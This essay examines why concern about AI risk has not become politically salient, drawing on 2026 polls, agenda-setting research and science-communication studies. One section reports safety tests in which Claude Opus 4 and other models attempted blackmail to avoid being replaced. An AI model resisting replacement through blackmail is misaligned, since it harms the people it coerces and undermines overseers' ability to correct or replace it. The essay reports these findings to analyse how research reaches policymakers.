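# Public attention and the regulation of AI risk: can academic communication create the pressure that policy needs?

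## How concern about AI risk differs from political salience

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm, such as lost jobs, fraud, cyberattacks or systems that people can no longer control. Researchers have warned of it through academic communication, which includes papers, expert reports, testimony, open letters and media comment. Many of them want laws that bind the companies building the most capable systems. To pass such laws, politicians must spend time on them and stand up to opponents, which they tend to do when voters, donors or organised groups give them a reason. Public opinion on AI seems at first to give them a strong reason to act.

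In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less, according to *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more, as did 57% of people who say they love the technology. But early that year AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, according to *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, cite figures from the pollster David Shor showing that it had risen to 22nd by September, about level with crime. They also report that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, so people can evidently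 believe this and still vote on other issues.

### Concern, salience and political pressure

Concern is the share of people who say, when asked, that an issue worries them or needs action. Salience is how high people rank an issue against all others, especially when deciding how to vote or act. Political pressure means the rewards or penalties that make a politician act, such as votes, calls, donations and campaign attacks.

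A voter can be very concerned about AI while its salience to her is close to zero, and she then puts almost no pressure on politicians to regulate it. Ruth, a hypothetical voter, drives a school bus in a competitive congressional district. She tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI more and that the technology is moving too fast. Her concern is sincere, because her daughter is training as a paralegal and Ruth has read that software now does much of that work. But when the pollster asks which issue matters most to her vote, she names the price of groceries, then health insurance, then schools. AI would come about twentieth. In November she votes for the candidate who promises lower prices, without knowing that he has opposed every AI bill before his committee. She has never called his office about AI or given money to anyone who campaigns on it. He wins, and his polling, call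 logs and accounts contain no sign that his record on AI lost him a vote.

Moving AI up Ruth's list would not be enough to change this. She would also have to see a difference between the candidates on AI and be willing to switch her vote, call, donate or campaign because of it. Many Americans have no obvious side to take. In July 2026, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. This was the highest share among twelve policy areas, followed by 33% on the budget deficit.

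If 3% of voters in a House race with 300,000 votes ranked AI as their top issue, that would be 9,000 people. If one in ten of them crossed party lines over it, all in the same direction, 900 votes would move from one candidate to the other, shifting the margin by 1,800 votes, or 0.6 percentage points. The one in ten is an assumption, but even a much higher figure would decide only close races.

Politicians also respond to what they think voters care about, which they may get wrong. Before the midterms, the Washington outlet Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff to pick the three issues that would matter most to Americans in choosing a candidate. Of those surveyed, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living, while 6% chose AI and data centres. Few offices seem to have expected their position on AI to lose them votes.

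A few people with strong motives and money can also create pressure when public salience is low. Leading the Future, a political network supported by Silicon Valley investors and the OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in backing at its launch in August 2025 (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Such groups have the most influence when the public isn't paying attention, which the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls quiet politics.

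Electoral rules also limit how far American findings apply to other countries. In Germany, a party that wins 5% of the national vote enters parliament, so a small group of voters who put one issue first can elect their own members. In the United States, the same 5% spread evenly across congressional districts would win no seats.

### How wording changes the level of concern

Polls can easily mismeasure concern because respondents answer a question that someone else chose. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) describes five national polls from 2026 in which 55% to 77% of respondents said that AI is moving too fast, or that companies should slow down or stop.

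| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Answers in favour of a slower pace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | How quickly the use of AI is moving | Too quickly | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | Stop (12%), slow down (43%) | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | What AI companies should do about powerful AI systems | Stop until their safety can be evaluated (30%), slow down until then (47%) | 77% |
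| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | How quickly AI technology is developing | Too fast | 64% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | How quickly AI is advancing | Too quickly | 71% |

The lowest and highest figures come from polls taken in consecutive weeks. CBS and Quinnipiac both surveyed adults and offered four answers ranging from stopping to speeding up. But Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and specified that stopping or slowing would last until their safety can be evaluated, which gave a reason for the pause and made it temporary. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% supported stopping and 14% supported the current pace, compared with 12% and 37% in the CBS poll. Sampling error of around three points in each poll cannot explain gaps that large.

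YouGov conducted two of the five polls, about two weeks apart. In its poll for The Economist, 71% said AI was advancing too quickly, while in its poll for CBS, 55% said companies should stop or slow down. Presumably it is easier to call something too fast than to tell an industry to slow down. Among Republicans, the figures were 59% and only 41%, so advocates and opponents could cite different polls on whether the majority is bipartisan.

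These wordings were not randomly assigned to respondents, so they do not explain the whole spread. The Economist and Fox polled registered voters, while the other three polled all adults, and Fox conducted its poll months before AI executives publicly called for slower development in September. A March 2026 poll by Blue Rose Research gives clearer evidence that wording affects the results. Some 52% of respondents were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, but 56% were concerned when asked about losing a job in the next year because of AI. The second question covers only some of the job losses covered by the first, so it should not have drawn more concern. Mentioning AI apparently prompted some of the concern that the poll recorded.

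### How pollsters measure salience

To measure salience, a pollster has to make issues compete. The oldest way is to ask an open question with no list of answers, as Gallup has done since the 1930s by asking Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, Daniller and colleagues used a variant, asking registered voters which one issue they would most like to hear their congressional candidates talk about. Of those voters, 29% named economic issues, 9% government ethics and reform, and 7% immigration, while fewer than 4% named AI.

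An open question shows what is already on people's minds, which is probably the closest a survey gets to what they think about when they vote. But as the political scientist Christopher Wlezien pointed out in 2005, "most important problem" combines how much an issue matters to people with how badly they think it is going. Someone may care a great deal about national defence and never name it in peacetime. This difficulty is greater with AI, because much of the harm that researchers warn about lies in the future, and people may not see a future harm as a problem the country has now.

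Closed lists remind people of issues they might have forgotten, and the results depend on how many issues they may choose. Navigator Research lets respondents pick the five issues they think the president and Congress should focus on. The share picking AI was 7% in December 2025, 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was on a par with crime and taxes but well behind inflation (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%). Because each respondent has five choices, 21% here is a far weaker showing than 21% on a list that allows one. The trend is therefore more informative than the level. The December figure comes from Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, a survey of 1,000 registered voters, and a rise of 14 points is well beyond what chance would produce in samples of that size. Over the same ten months, salience tripled while concern, as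 measured by support for more regulation, rose only from 60% to 66%.

A ranking shows where AI stands among other issues but not how far apart they are. The top issue may lead the second by twenty points while ten issues in the middle are within a point or two of each other. Rank also depends on what else is on the list. If a pollster splits the cost of living into groceries, rent and energy, everything below it drops two places. AI's rise from 29th to 22nd in the Blue Rose figures therefore shows a real advance only if the two lists were similar, though the tripling in Navigator's figures makes an advance likely.

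Rating scales remove the competition between issues, because respondents rate each issue separately and may call all of them important. Harbath's polling memo for the Rainey Center, *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81% of American voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. The question combines two aims, and respondents could agree without ranking either above other issues. Such a question measures something closer to concern than to salience, even when it mentions an election.

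### Tracing two figures from the 2026 midterms

Three days after the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center published a *Tech Insider* notice on its website with a headline stating that 56% had cited AI in their vote. The following week, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI had been "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes.

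The notice names no poll, but its figure matches the NBC News exit poll that Lundry (2026) breaks down in *Data Center Doldrums*. NBC asked voters how large a factor "AI and data centers" had been in their vote for Congress. It was crucial for 23% and a major factor for 33%, or 56% combined. Voters rated each issue separately, and other issues scored higher: government corruption 90%, the cost of living 89%, the war in Iran 74% and immigration enforcement 73%. The five figures add up to 382%, so the average voter rated nearly four of the five issues as crucial or major.

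Mills, who reported the webinar, does not give Cygnal's exact question. Buchanan's phrase "bottom option" suggests that people chose what had mattered most from a closed list. A voter who thought AI was the second most important issue in the country would not be counted under AI on such a list. Ruth's answers show how both results can be right. Outside the polling station, she would call prices crucial and AI a major factor, so NBC would count her among the 56%, but she would say prices if Cygnal asked what drove her vote.

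An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot, which Lundry describes, gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from the form of the question. In late October TrueDot randomly split a sample of 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. Of everyone in that half, 33% said data centres had influenced them. Letting people say "no" first thus lowered the share by 24 points. When TrueDot asked the same voters for the single most important issue in their vote, 3% chose data centres, which ranked 14th of 15. OpenAI paid for the survey and had an interest in a low number, but that does not easily explain a difference between two random halves of one sample.

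Other polls show the same pattern. About one in four respondents to the AP Voter Poll called AI data centres crucial, close to NBC's 23%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also described data centres as a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. This may not be independent confirmation, because American networks have often shared exit-poll data. In August, Cygnal's *Poll* (2026) had found that 44% of likely voters expected new AI data centres to affect the country badly, while inflation and the economy led the list of priorities for Congress by 11 points.

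Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) defends the higher reading. In a pre-election NBC poll, too, 3% of voters had named data centres as the most important issue. The article replies that practically nobody would have named them in 2024, and that anger about data centres adds to the anger about prices, which voters did put first. Both are good points. But the article's subheading also says that a majority of voters called data centres "a top issue", when those voters had rated the issue on its own and had not ranked it against others.

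The 56% is also hard to read as alarm about AI risk because NBC's item combined AI with data centres, which people often dislike for other reasons. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, against 15% for harms from AI. Local voters who rejected data centres almost everywhere on the same day may have been voting on their power bills. Cygnal's post-election survey is better evidence of attitudes to AI itself. The respondents who put AI last among the influences on their vote also placed AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

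### How issues reach the political agenda

Polls can show that AI became a more prominent issue during 2026, but not what makes an issue prominent or what happens to it afterwards. Political scientists and communication researchers use the term "agenda-setting" for the process by which some issues, and not others, get attention from the media, the public and government.

Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) was the first well-known test of the idea that news coverage influences what people think about more than what they think. During the 1968 presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues mattered most, and compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received in the news those voters used. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.96. A correlation in one town could also mean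 that editors were following their readers, so Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder's *News That Matters* (1987) tested the direction of the effect by experiment. They showed volunteers edited television news over several days, and people who saw extra stories about a problem came to rate it as more important. This means that a researcher can make AI risk more salient without changing anyone's opinion, provided that the coverage is heavy enough and lasts.

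Public attention does not automatically produce law. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government and describes policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and debate proposals, often for years before there is demand for them. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government, the national mood and campaigns by organised groups. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political willingness coincide. Advocates whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs try to join the three before the window closes. Kingdon also found that academics had more influence over the proposals under discussion than over which subjects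 government took up. Presidents, members of Congress and the media did more to set those subjects.

Focusing events are sudden, visible events, such as disasters or scandals, that draw attention to a problem and can open a window for policy change. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), added that the public and policymakers learn of such an event at almost the same time, so officials and industry lose their usual head start in interpreting it. Some disasters changed policy much more than others, partly depending on whether an organised group had a proposal ready.

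Anthony Downs's essay *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) describes a five-stage issue-attention cycle. At first, a problem alarms experts but few others. Then the public discovers it and is confident of a quick solution. Next, people realise how much a solution would require and who benefits from the present arrangement. Interest then declines as they grow discouraged or bored and another issue takes over. In the last stage, attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but agencies and programmes created at the height of interest often survive. Downs expected this cycle for problems that directly hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many people or a powerful few, and are no longer exciting. AI risk arguably meets the first two conditions today. If AI began to harm most households in ways they could see, the cycle would be a poorer guide.

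Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), followed issues over decades and found long periods of stability broken by sudden change, a pattern they call punctuated equilibrium. A small circle of agencies, companies and congressional committees usually controls a policy area, helped by its favourable public image. Such a circle controlled civilian nuclear power in the United States in the 1950s, when most coverage presented the technology as cheap energy and progress. Critics, including some scientists, began to publicise its dangers and took their case to courts, state regulators and other committees that the industry did not control. Each defeat for the industry brought more hostile coverage, which attracted more opponents, and within a few years arrangements that had looked permanent collapsed. An issue's low rank in one year is therefore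 a poor predictor of its rank in the next.

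## Why academic communication rarely produces public attention

A researcher's warning puts pressure on politicians only after several other things happen. The researcher publishes a technical finding in a paper, journalists report on it, and enough press coverage makes the public worry. Some of the worried people then demand a law, and politicians who refuse lose votes, money or allies.

Research loses some of its influence at each step between a finding and political pressure. A finding takes months to become a paper, and researchers add qualifications in that time. A journalist then has to notice the paper, and tends to leave out details that don't fit a short story. Coverage makes an issue salient only if it is heavy and lasts. Worried people make a demand only if they know what to ask for and whom to ask. The demand puts pressure on a politician only if enough people act on it, and Ruth,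 the bus driver, never did.

Suppose only a fifth of findings made it through each of these five links. About one in 3,000 would ever do a politician any political harm, and doubling the share that reached the press would raise this only to about two in 3,000. The true rates are unknown, but for AI the later links look weakest. Concern is already widespread while salience is low, so a researcher who makes more people worried is working on the link that is already strongest.

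Findings can also reach officials directly, without public attention, though few do. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), a Leiden University study, checked more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019 against a worldwide index of policy documents and found that only 3.9% were cited. The share was 12.3% in the social sciences and humanities but 0.93% in mathematics and computer science, according to a summary of the study in *Sci2Pol* (2025). The share for AI research has probably risen since, because citations take years to build up and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

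### Careers and peer review

Universities promote researchers mainly for papers, grants and citations. *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work in review, promotion and tenure documents?* (Juan Pablo Alperin and colleagues, 2019) examined 864 such documents from 129 American and Canadian universities. Many praised public engagement, but they usually counted it as service, which carries less weight than research. However, *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (Pablo Jensen and colleagues, 2008) found that French scientists who did outreach also published more, and that outreach didn't harm their promotion prospects. The main drawback is probably that outreach takes time researchers could spend on papers.

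Peer review adds a delay that matters more in AI than in slower fields. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers public discussion of language models up to December 2024, but it was presented in April 2026, after developers had replaced those models.

Researchers have partly avoided the delay by posting papers online as preprints, before reviewers approve them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on possible American AI rules and found that 41.9% of the citations to research were to preprints. Of the individual preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Slow review therefore no longer keeps research from regulators, although opponents can more easily dismiss a paper that no reviewer has checked.

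### Caution and hedging

In a 2006 court case, a lawyer for car makers asked the climate scientist James Hansen to name one glaciologist who publicly agreed that seas were likely to rise by more than a metre this century. Hansen could not do so on the spot, although relevant scientists had privately told him they were deeply concerned. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) blamed pressure on scientists to be conservative. He argued that journals more readily accept papers full of caveats, and that scientists who play down a danger seem more authoritative and get more funding. He admitted that he could not prove this. Part of his evidence was that the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after he published a 1981 paper on the likely effects of burning fossil fuels.

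Hansen also described how a caveat can be lost before research reaches the public. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres this century. The panel noted that it had left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of this range because it could not estimate them. Many news stories then reported that scientists had reduced their forecast.

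In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) looked for excessive caution in climate forecasts. In 2001 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 they rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The researchers found several such underestimates and fewer overestimates, including the temperature forecast in the IPCC's first report. They called this pattern "erring on the side of least drama" and argued that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one.

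Other climate scientists doubt this. In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, Gavin Schmidt (2019) argued that the examples show a preference for what scientists can quantify rather than a fear of drama. He added that plenty of scientists have made dramatic predictions, some of which failed. A fellow scientist replied under the article that such people are exceptions and that colleagues ridicule them. Later forecasts do not settle the dispute. In 2021 the IPCC's likely range for sea level rise by 2100 reached about one metre under very high emissions, well above the 2007 figure but far below the five metres that Hansen had suggested.

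AI researchers are more outspoken than this account suggests. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a public statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But their papers are still full of qualifications, and a reporter with 600 words has to drop most of them.

### The deficit model

Many scientists assume that the public would share their worries if it knew what they know. Researchers call this the deficit model, because it treats a lack of knowledge as the problem. The National Academies (2016) wrote in *New Report Recommends Research Agenda for Effective Science Communication* that this is the most widely held model of what audiences need, but that it is wrong.

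The evidence against it comes mostly from surveys. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Nick Allum and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 surveys from 40 countries and found a correlation of about 0.08 between knowing scientific facts and having a favourable attitude to science, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitude. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (Dan Kahan and colleagues, 2012) found that the Americans who knew most about science were no more worried about climate change than the rest, but were the most divided along cultural lines.

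*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes a similar gap for AI in Europe. People who were interested in AI and looked for information about it knew more about European Union rules, but this did not translate directly into support for regulation. Support depended more on whether respondents thought current rules went far enough. This was a survey, so it can show which answers go together but not how respondents would react to new information.

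Critics of the deficit model may also have concluded too much from their evidence. Besley and Yeo (2026), in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, point out that the weak relationship between knowledge and attitudes concerns textbook knowledge. Well-designed messages about risks and benefits, what other people do, or what the audience can do have changed beliefs, even when communication went only one way. A lecture on how neural networks work will therefore probably change few minds about regulation, but an account of what could go wrong and what voters could ask for has a better chance.

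### Disagreement, victims and demands

Journalists often handle a scientific dispute by quoting both sides. For *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural causes explain it, long after most climate scientists had accepted that humans contribute. Such coverage can weaken support for a law. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, a survey experiment by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014), found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support.

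Much of the disagreement about AI risk is real. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers from late 2023. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10% or more. A journalist who quoted one alarmed and one relaxed researcher would represent the field fairly, but readers could still conclude that nobody knows enough to act.

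A problem also becomes political more easily when people can see who suffers and who is to blame. Deborah Stone made this argument in *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (1989): advocates have to show that a hardship results from somebody's actions and not from fate. Warnings about AI that escapes human control usually lack an identifiable victim, because the harm lies in the future. The culprit is unclear too, since the warnings may concern a whole industry, a race between countries or the technology itself. (Extinction framing may also meet psychological resistance.)

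Many papers also make no specific demand. They conclude that developers need better evaluations or that the question needs more research, and a voter can't ask a candidate to support either. A specific demand doesn't guarantee success, but without one, even a frightened reader has nothing to act on.

### Which AI risks the news covers

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms described in 12,385 news articles published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered deliberate misuse such as disinformation and cyberattacks, and 20.0% covered failures and safety problems of AI systems. This third category included chatbots with weak safeguards as well as machines that escape control, so fewer than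 one in five American articles can have been about machines escaping control. Over-reliance on AI and the gradual loss of human autonomy received the least coverage in all six countries.

These articles also gave more concrete examples of discrimination than of loss of control. Journalists could report that police had arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, because facial recognition software wrongly matched her face to a carjacking suspect. When they wrote about loss of control, they described a threat to "human civilization".

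American outlets also gave some risks a partisan meaning. Misuse appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets, which warned that the government would "make AI woke", and in 36.2% of articles from left-wing outlets, which warned that AI would spread far-right propaganda. Discrimination appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones. The supposed victims were often conservatives in right-wing outlets and people of colour in left-wing ones.

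Allaham and colleagues did not find such language in coverage of AI safety failures. Right-wing outlets wrote more about catastrophe, and left-wing outlets wrote more about flimsy safeguards. This suggests that researchers who warn about loss of control could still find an audience on both sides. But the evidence is thin. The sample included only about 460 articles from right-wing outlets, and the team could download only 17.5% of the articles it had selected, which left out most paywalled ones.

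Coverage of a single field can leave out most risks. Zhou and colleagues analysed 21,773 items about language models in health, including news stories, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts. The tone was mostly positive and became more so over time. Most items described isolated cases, and when they mentioned a risk, it was usually wrong information. Few explained that a language model generates new text instead of looking up facts. News stories and press releases did more than TikTok and Reddit to put cases in a wider context. But press releases come from universities and medical centres, so these institutions, like journalists, also leave out risks.

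### Whom journalists quote and legislators hear

In 2018, nearly 60% of articles about AI in six British news outlets focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics 17%.

Academics who appear in the news often have ties to companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted news mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited academic AI experts in each of Britain and the United States. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions. More than half of the experts had never appeared in the news, and academic citations did not predict who had. Companies may have hired academics who were already famous, so the affiliation may not have caused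 the coverage. But companies also send reporters a steady supply of press releases, and journalists short of time told the researchers that they go back to people who reliably give good quotes.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found an even larger imbalance in *The New York Times*'s AI coverage from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry, and academics shared the remaining 33% with officials, campaigners and everyone else. The newspaper tended to present experts from outside the industry as sceptics. These figures describe technology reporting before AI became an election issue, and political reporters may well have contacted different people in 2026.

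Academics were better represented at the first big Senate hearings on AI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. According to the paper, industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of these ran or represented technology companies. About seven were academics, at least three of whom had present or past ties to industry.

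Later committees chose different kinds of witnesses. According to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*, the witnesses at a House hearing on AI regulation in May 2025 included an investor and representatives of the US Chamber of Commerce and a free-market think tank, and Democrats invited one witness to defend state laws. The majority party chooses most witnesses, so these lists reflect who controls Congress as much as the standing of academics.

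Testifying does not guarantee influence. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the academics Leach lists, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. At the hearing where they both testified, the subcommittee's chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, mentioned experts' calls for a pause and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Caveats disappeared in the Senate as well. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told senators that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

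Of the comments to regulators that Tran and colleagues studied, the largest group came from businesses, but university comments cited research about eight times as often as business comments of the same length. Agencies do not necessarily act on the comments they receive. Tran and colleagues cite research on 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the rule's binding text.

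Academic advice can also be hard to tell apart from industry advice. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reported that academics at an AI roundtable held by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna had received undisclosed funding from large technology companies or their executives.

### From a blackmail experiment to Congress

One of the best-known AI safety findings of 2025 came from a company, Anthropic, which published a report in May on tests of its new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model played an assistant at a fictional company. It read in emails that an engineer would soon replace it with another system, and that the engineer was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately limited the model to two options, accepting its replacement or blackmailing the engineer over the affair. It attempted blackmail in 84% of trials, even when the emails described its replacement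 as sharing its values.

The finding reached the press within a day. The BBC's headline was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The article explained that the model had faced only two options, but someone who read only the headline would not have known this. In June, *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) reported similar behaviour in models from several developers, at rates of up to 96%. Aengus Lynch and colleagues also said they knew of no such case in real use.

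This finding had advantages that most papers lack. It involved a machine threatening an engineer, the authors did not wait for peer review, and Anthropic had a communications department. It therefore got through the first two links easily, but there is little sign that it influenced many voters. Seven months after the report, few voters saw AI as a priority for Washington.

At a House hearing in June 2025 on why American AI must lead China's, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the blackmail finding in an argument about competition with China. He said that nobody would want a system that sometimes attempts blackmail to design its own successor, so the country needed safety research in order to win. In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed federal testing of advanced systems for dangers that included scheming. Congress has not passed their bill, and there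 is no evidence that the blackmail experiment prompted it.

By March 2026 a Senate subcommittee was using "safety" to mean a benefit of AI rather than protection from its risks. At its hearing "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care", industry witnesses described AI as a way to fill labour shortages and save lives, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat*.

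### Obstacles that academics share with others

Academic promotion rules, peer review and heavy hedging seem to explain only part of academics' failure to draw public attention to AI risk. If they were the main obstacles, people outside academia, who don't face the first two and tend to hedge less, should have done much better. The heads of leading AI companies have warned of catastrophe since 2023, with access to the press that few professors have, yet AI was still a low priority for American voters in early 2026. The comparison is imperfect, because people may discount a warning from someone who is selling the product.

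Academics have also attracted attention when the harm was easier to see. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The paper named the companies, which included IBM and Microsoft, and readers could easily imagine the consequences of similar errors in police work. Campaigners demanded that governments stop using facial recognition, and in May 2019 San Francisco banned its city agencies from doing so, though the paper was only one cause of the ban. Buolamwini and Gebru worked under the same system of careers and peer review as other academics, but they had identifiable victims and companies to blame, and campaigners could turn their finding into a simple demand. Anyone who warns of an unfamiliar future risk lacks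 most of these advantages, whether or not they work at a university.

### Whether public attention is a researcher's job

Some scientists reply that attracting public attention is not their job. When Hansen criticised scientific reticence, his impatience with caution dismayed some of his colleagues, according to a news article on BioEd Online. These scientists argue partly that researchers who campaign may lose credibility. Schmidt adds that no scientist knows with any certainty what effect a message will have once it is public. A bold warning may make an idea respectable or provoke a backlash, and expertise in climate models or neural networks does not help anyone predict which. Researchers who shade their findings to produce a reaction therefore give up accuracy for a benefit they can't foresee. Kingdon's finding that academics shape proposals more than agendas also supports a narrower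 role for scientists.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, whom Brysse and colleagues quote, thought that scientists face a "double ethical bind". They owe the public the whole truth, including every doubt, but like other people they want to prevent disasters, and for that they need media coverage, which leaves little room for doubts. Schneider hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective. Staying silent has a drawback too, because a reporter who can't reach an independent academic will probably call a company.

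Researchers and campaigners could divide the work. Researchers would publish, testify and answer reporters' questions, while campaign groups would turn findings into demands and organise the voters who care about them. Researchers would still have to speak up when a group overstated their results, even when the exaggeration helped a law they supported.

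## The case for working through expert consensus and officials

A law on advanced AI has to define which systems it covers, what developers must disclose and how soon they must report an accident. Few voters or politicians have views on such details, so a small number of officials, legislative staff and outside advisers shape much of the text. Some researchers conclude that persuading these people could be enough to get a good AI law, even if the public kept voting on other issues, such as grocery prices.

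A finding can get lost at fewer points on this route, because an adviser has only to reach an official and persuade her. If a fifth of findings survived each step, one in 25 would succeed this way, compared with about one in 3,000 by the longer route through the press and the public. Officials also want advisers to be cautious, whereas caution gets researchers less space in a short news story. Experts have also traditionally dominated technology policy, as Schiff (2024) points out in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, although governments increasingly invite the public to take part.

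### Epistemic communities

The political scientist Peter Haas gave this view its best-known theory in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who advise governments on a problem. By Haas's definition, its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. This excludes economists as a profession, who share standards of evidence but no single policy project, and lobby groups, whose members don't share such standards.

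Haas thought such a network gains influence because governments are uncertain. A minister facing an unfamiliar problem may not know what her country's interests are, so she asks experts how the problem works, and their answer shapes what she thinks those interests are. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and agencies, where their diagnosis becomes part of routine work and can remain in use after the minister leaves.

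Haas had seen this happen around the Mediterranean, where governments agreed on a plan against sea pollution in 1975. In *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), he found that the plan's strongest supporters were countries where marine scientists and their allies had gained access to decision-makers. He later explained the ozone treaty in a similar way. A weakness of the theory is that a government that already wants cleaner seas is more likely to hire marine scientists, so their presence may be partly a result of its policy.

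AI researchers as a whole don't form an epistemic community in this sense, because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and what governments should do. Those who study how advanced AI could cause severe harm come closer. But AI companies employ many of the people who know these systems best, so an uncertain minister can easily find experts who see the problem differently.

### The honest broker

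Haas's experts want a particular policy. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke, who studies science policy, described an adviser who doesn't push one. He distinguished four roles for advisers, using the example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A pure scientist only offers facts about nutrition. A science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever factual questions the visitor asks. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant, and an honest broker gives the visitor a guide to all the restaurants.

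An issue advocate on AI might tell a senator to require a licence for every large model. An honest broker would set out licensing, legal liability, compulsory disclosure and doing nothing, with the evidence on each, and let her choose. Pielke regarded all four roles as legitimate. He objected to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists present their own political preference as if the evidence required it. He also thought that a committee with varied members is usually a better honest broker than one person.

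### How advice reaches the people who draft rules

Advisory bodies are the most formal route, and a few have legal powers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the union. The Commission may then investigate, but the panel can't require it to.

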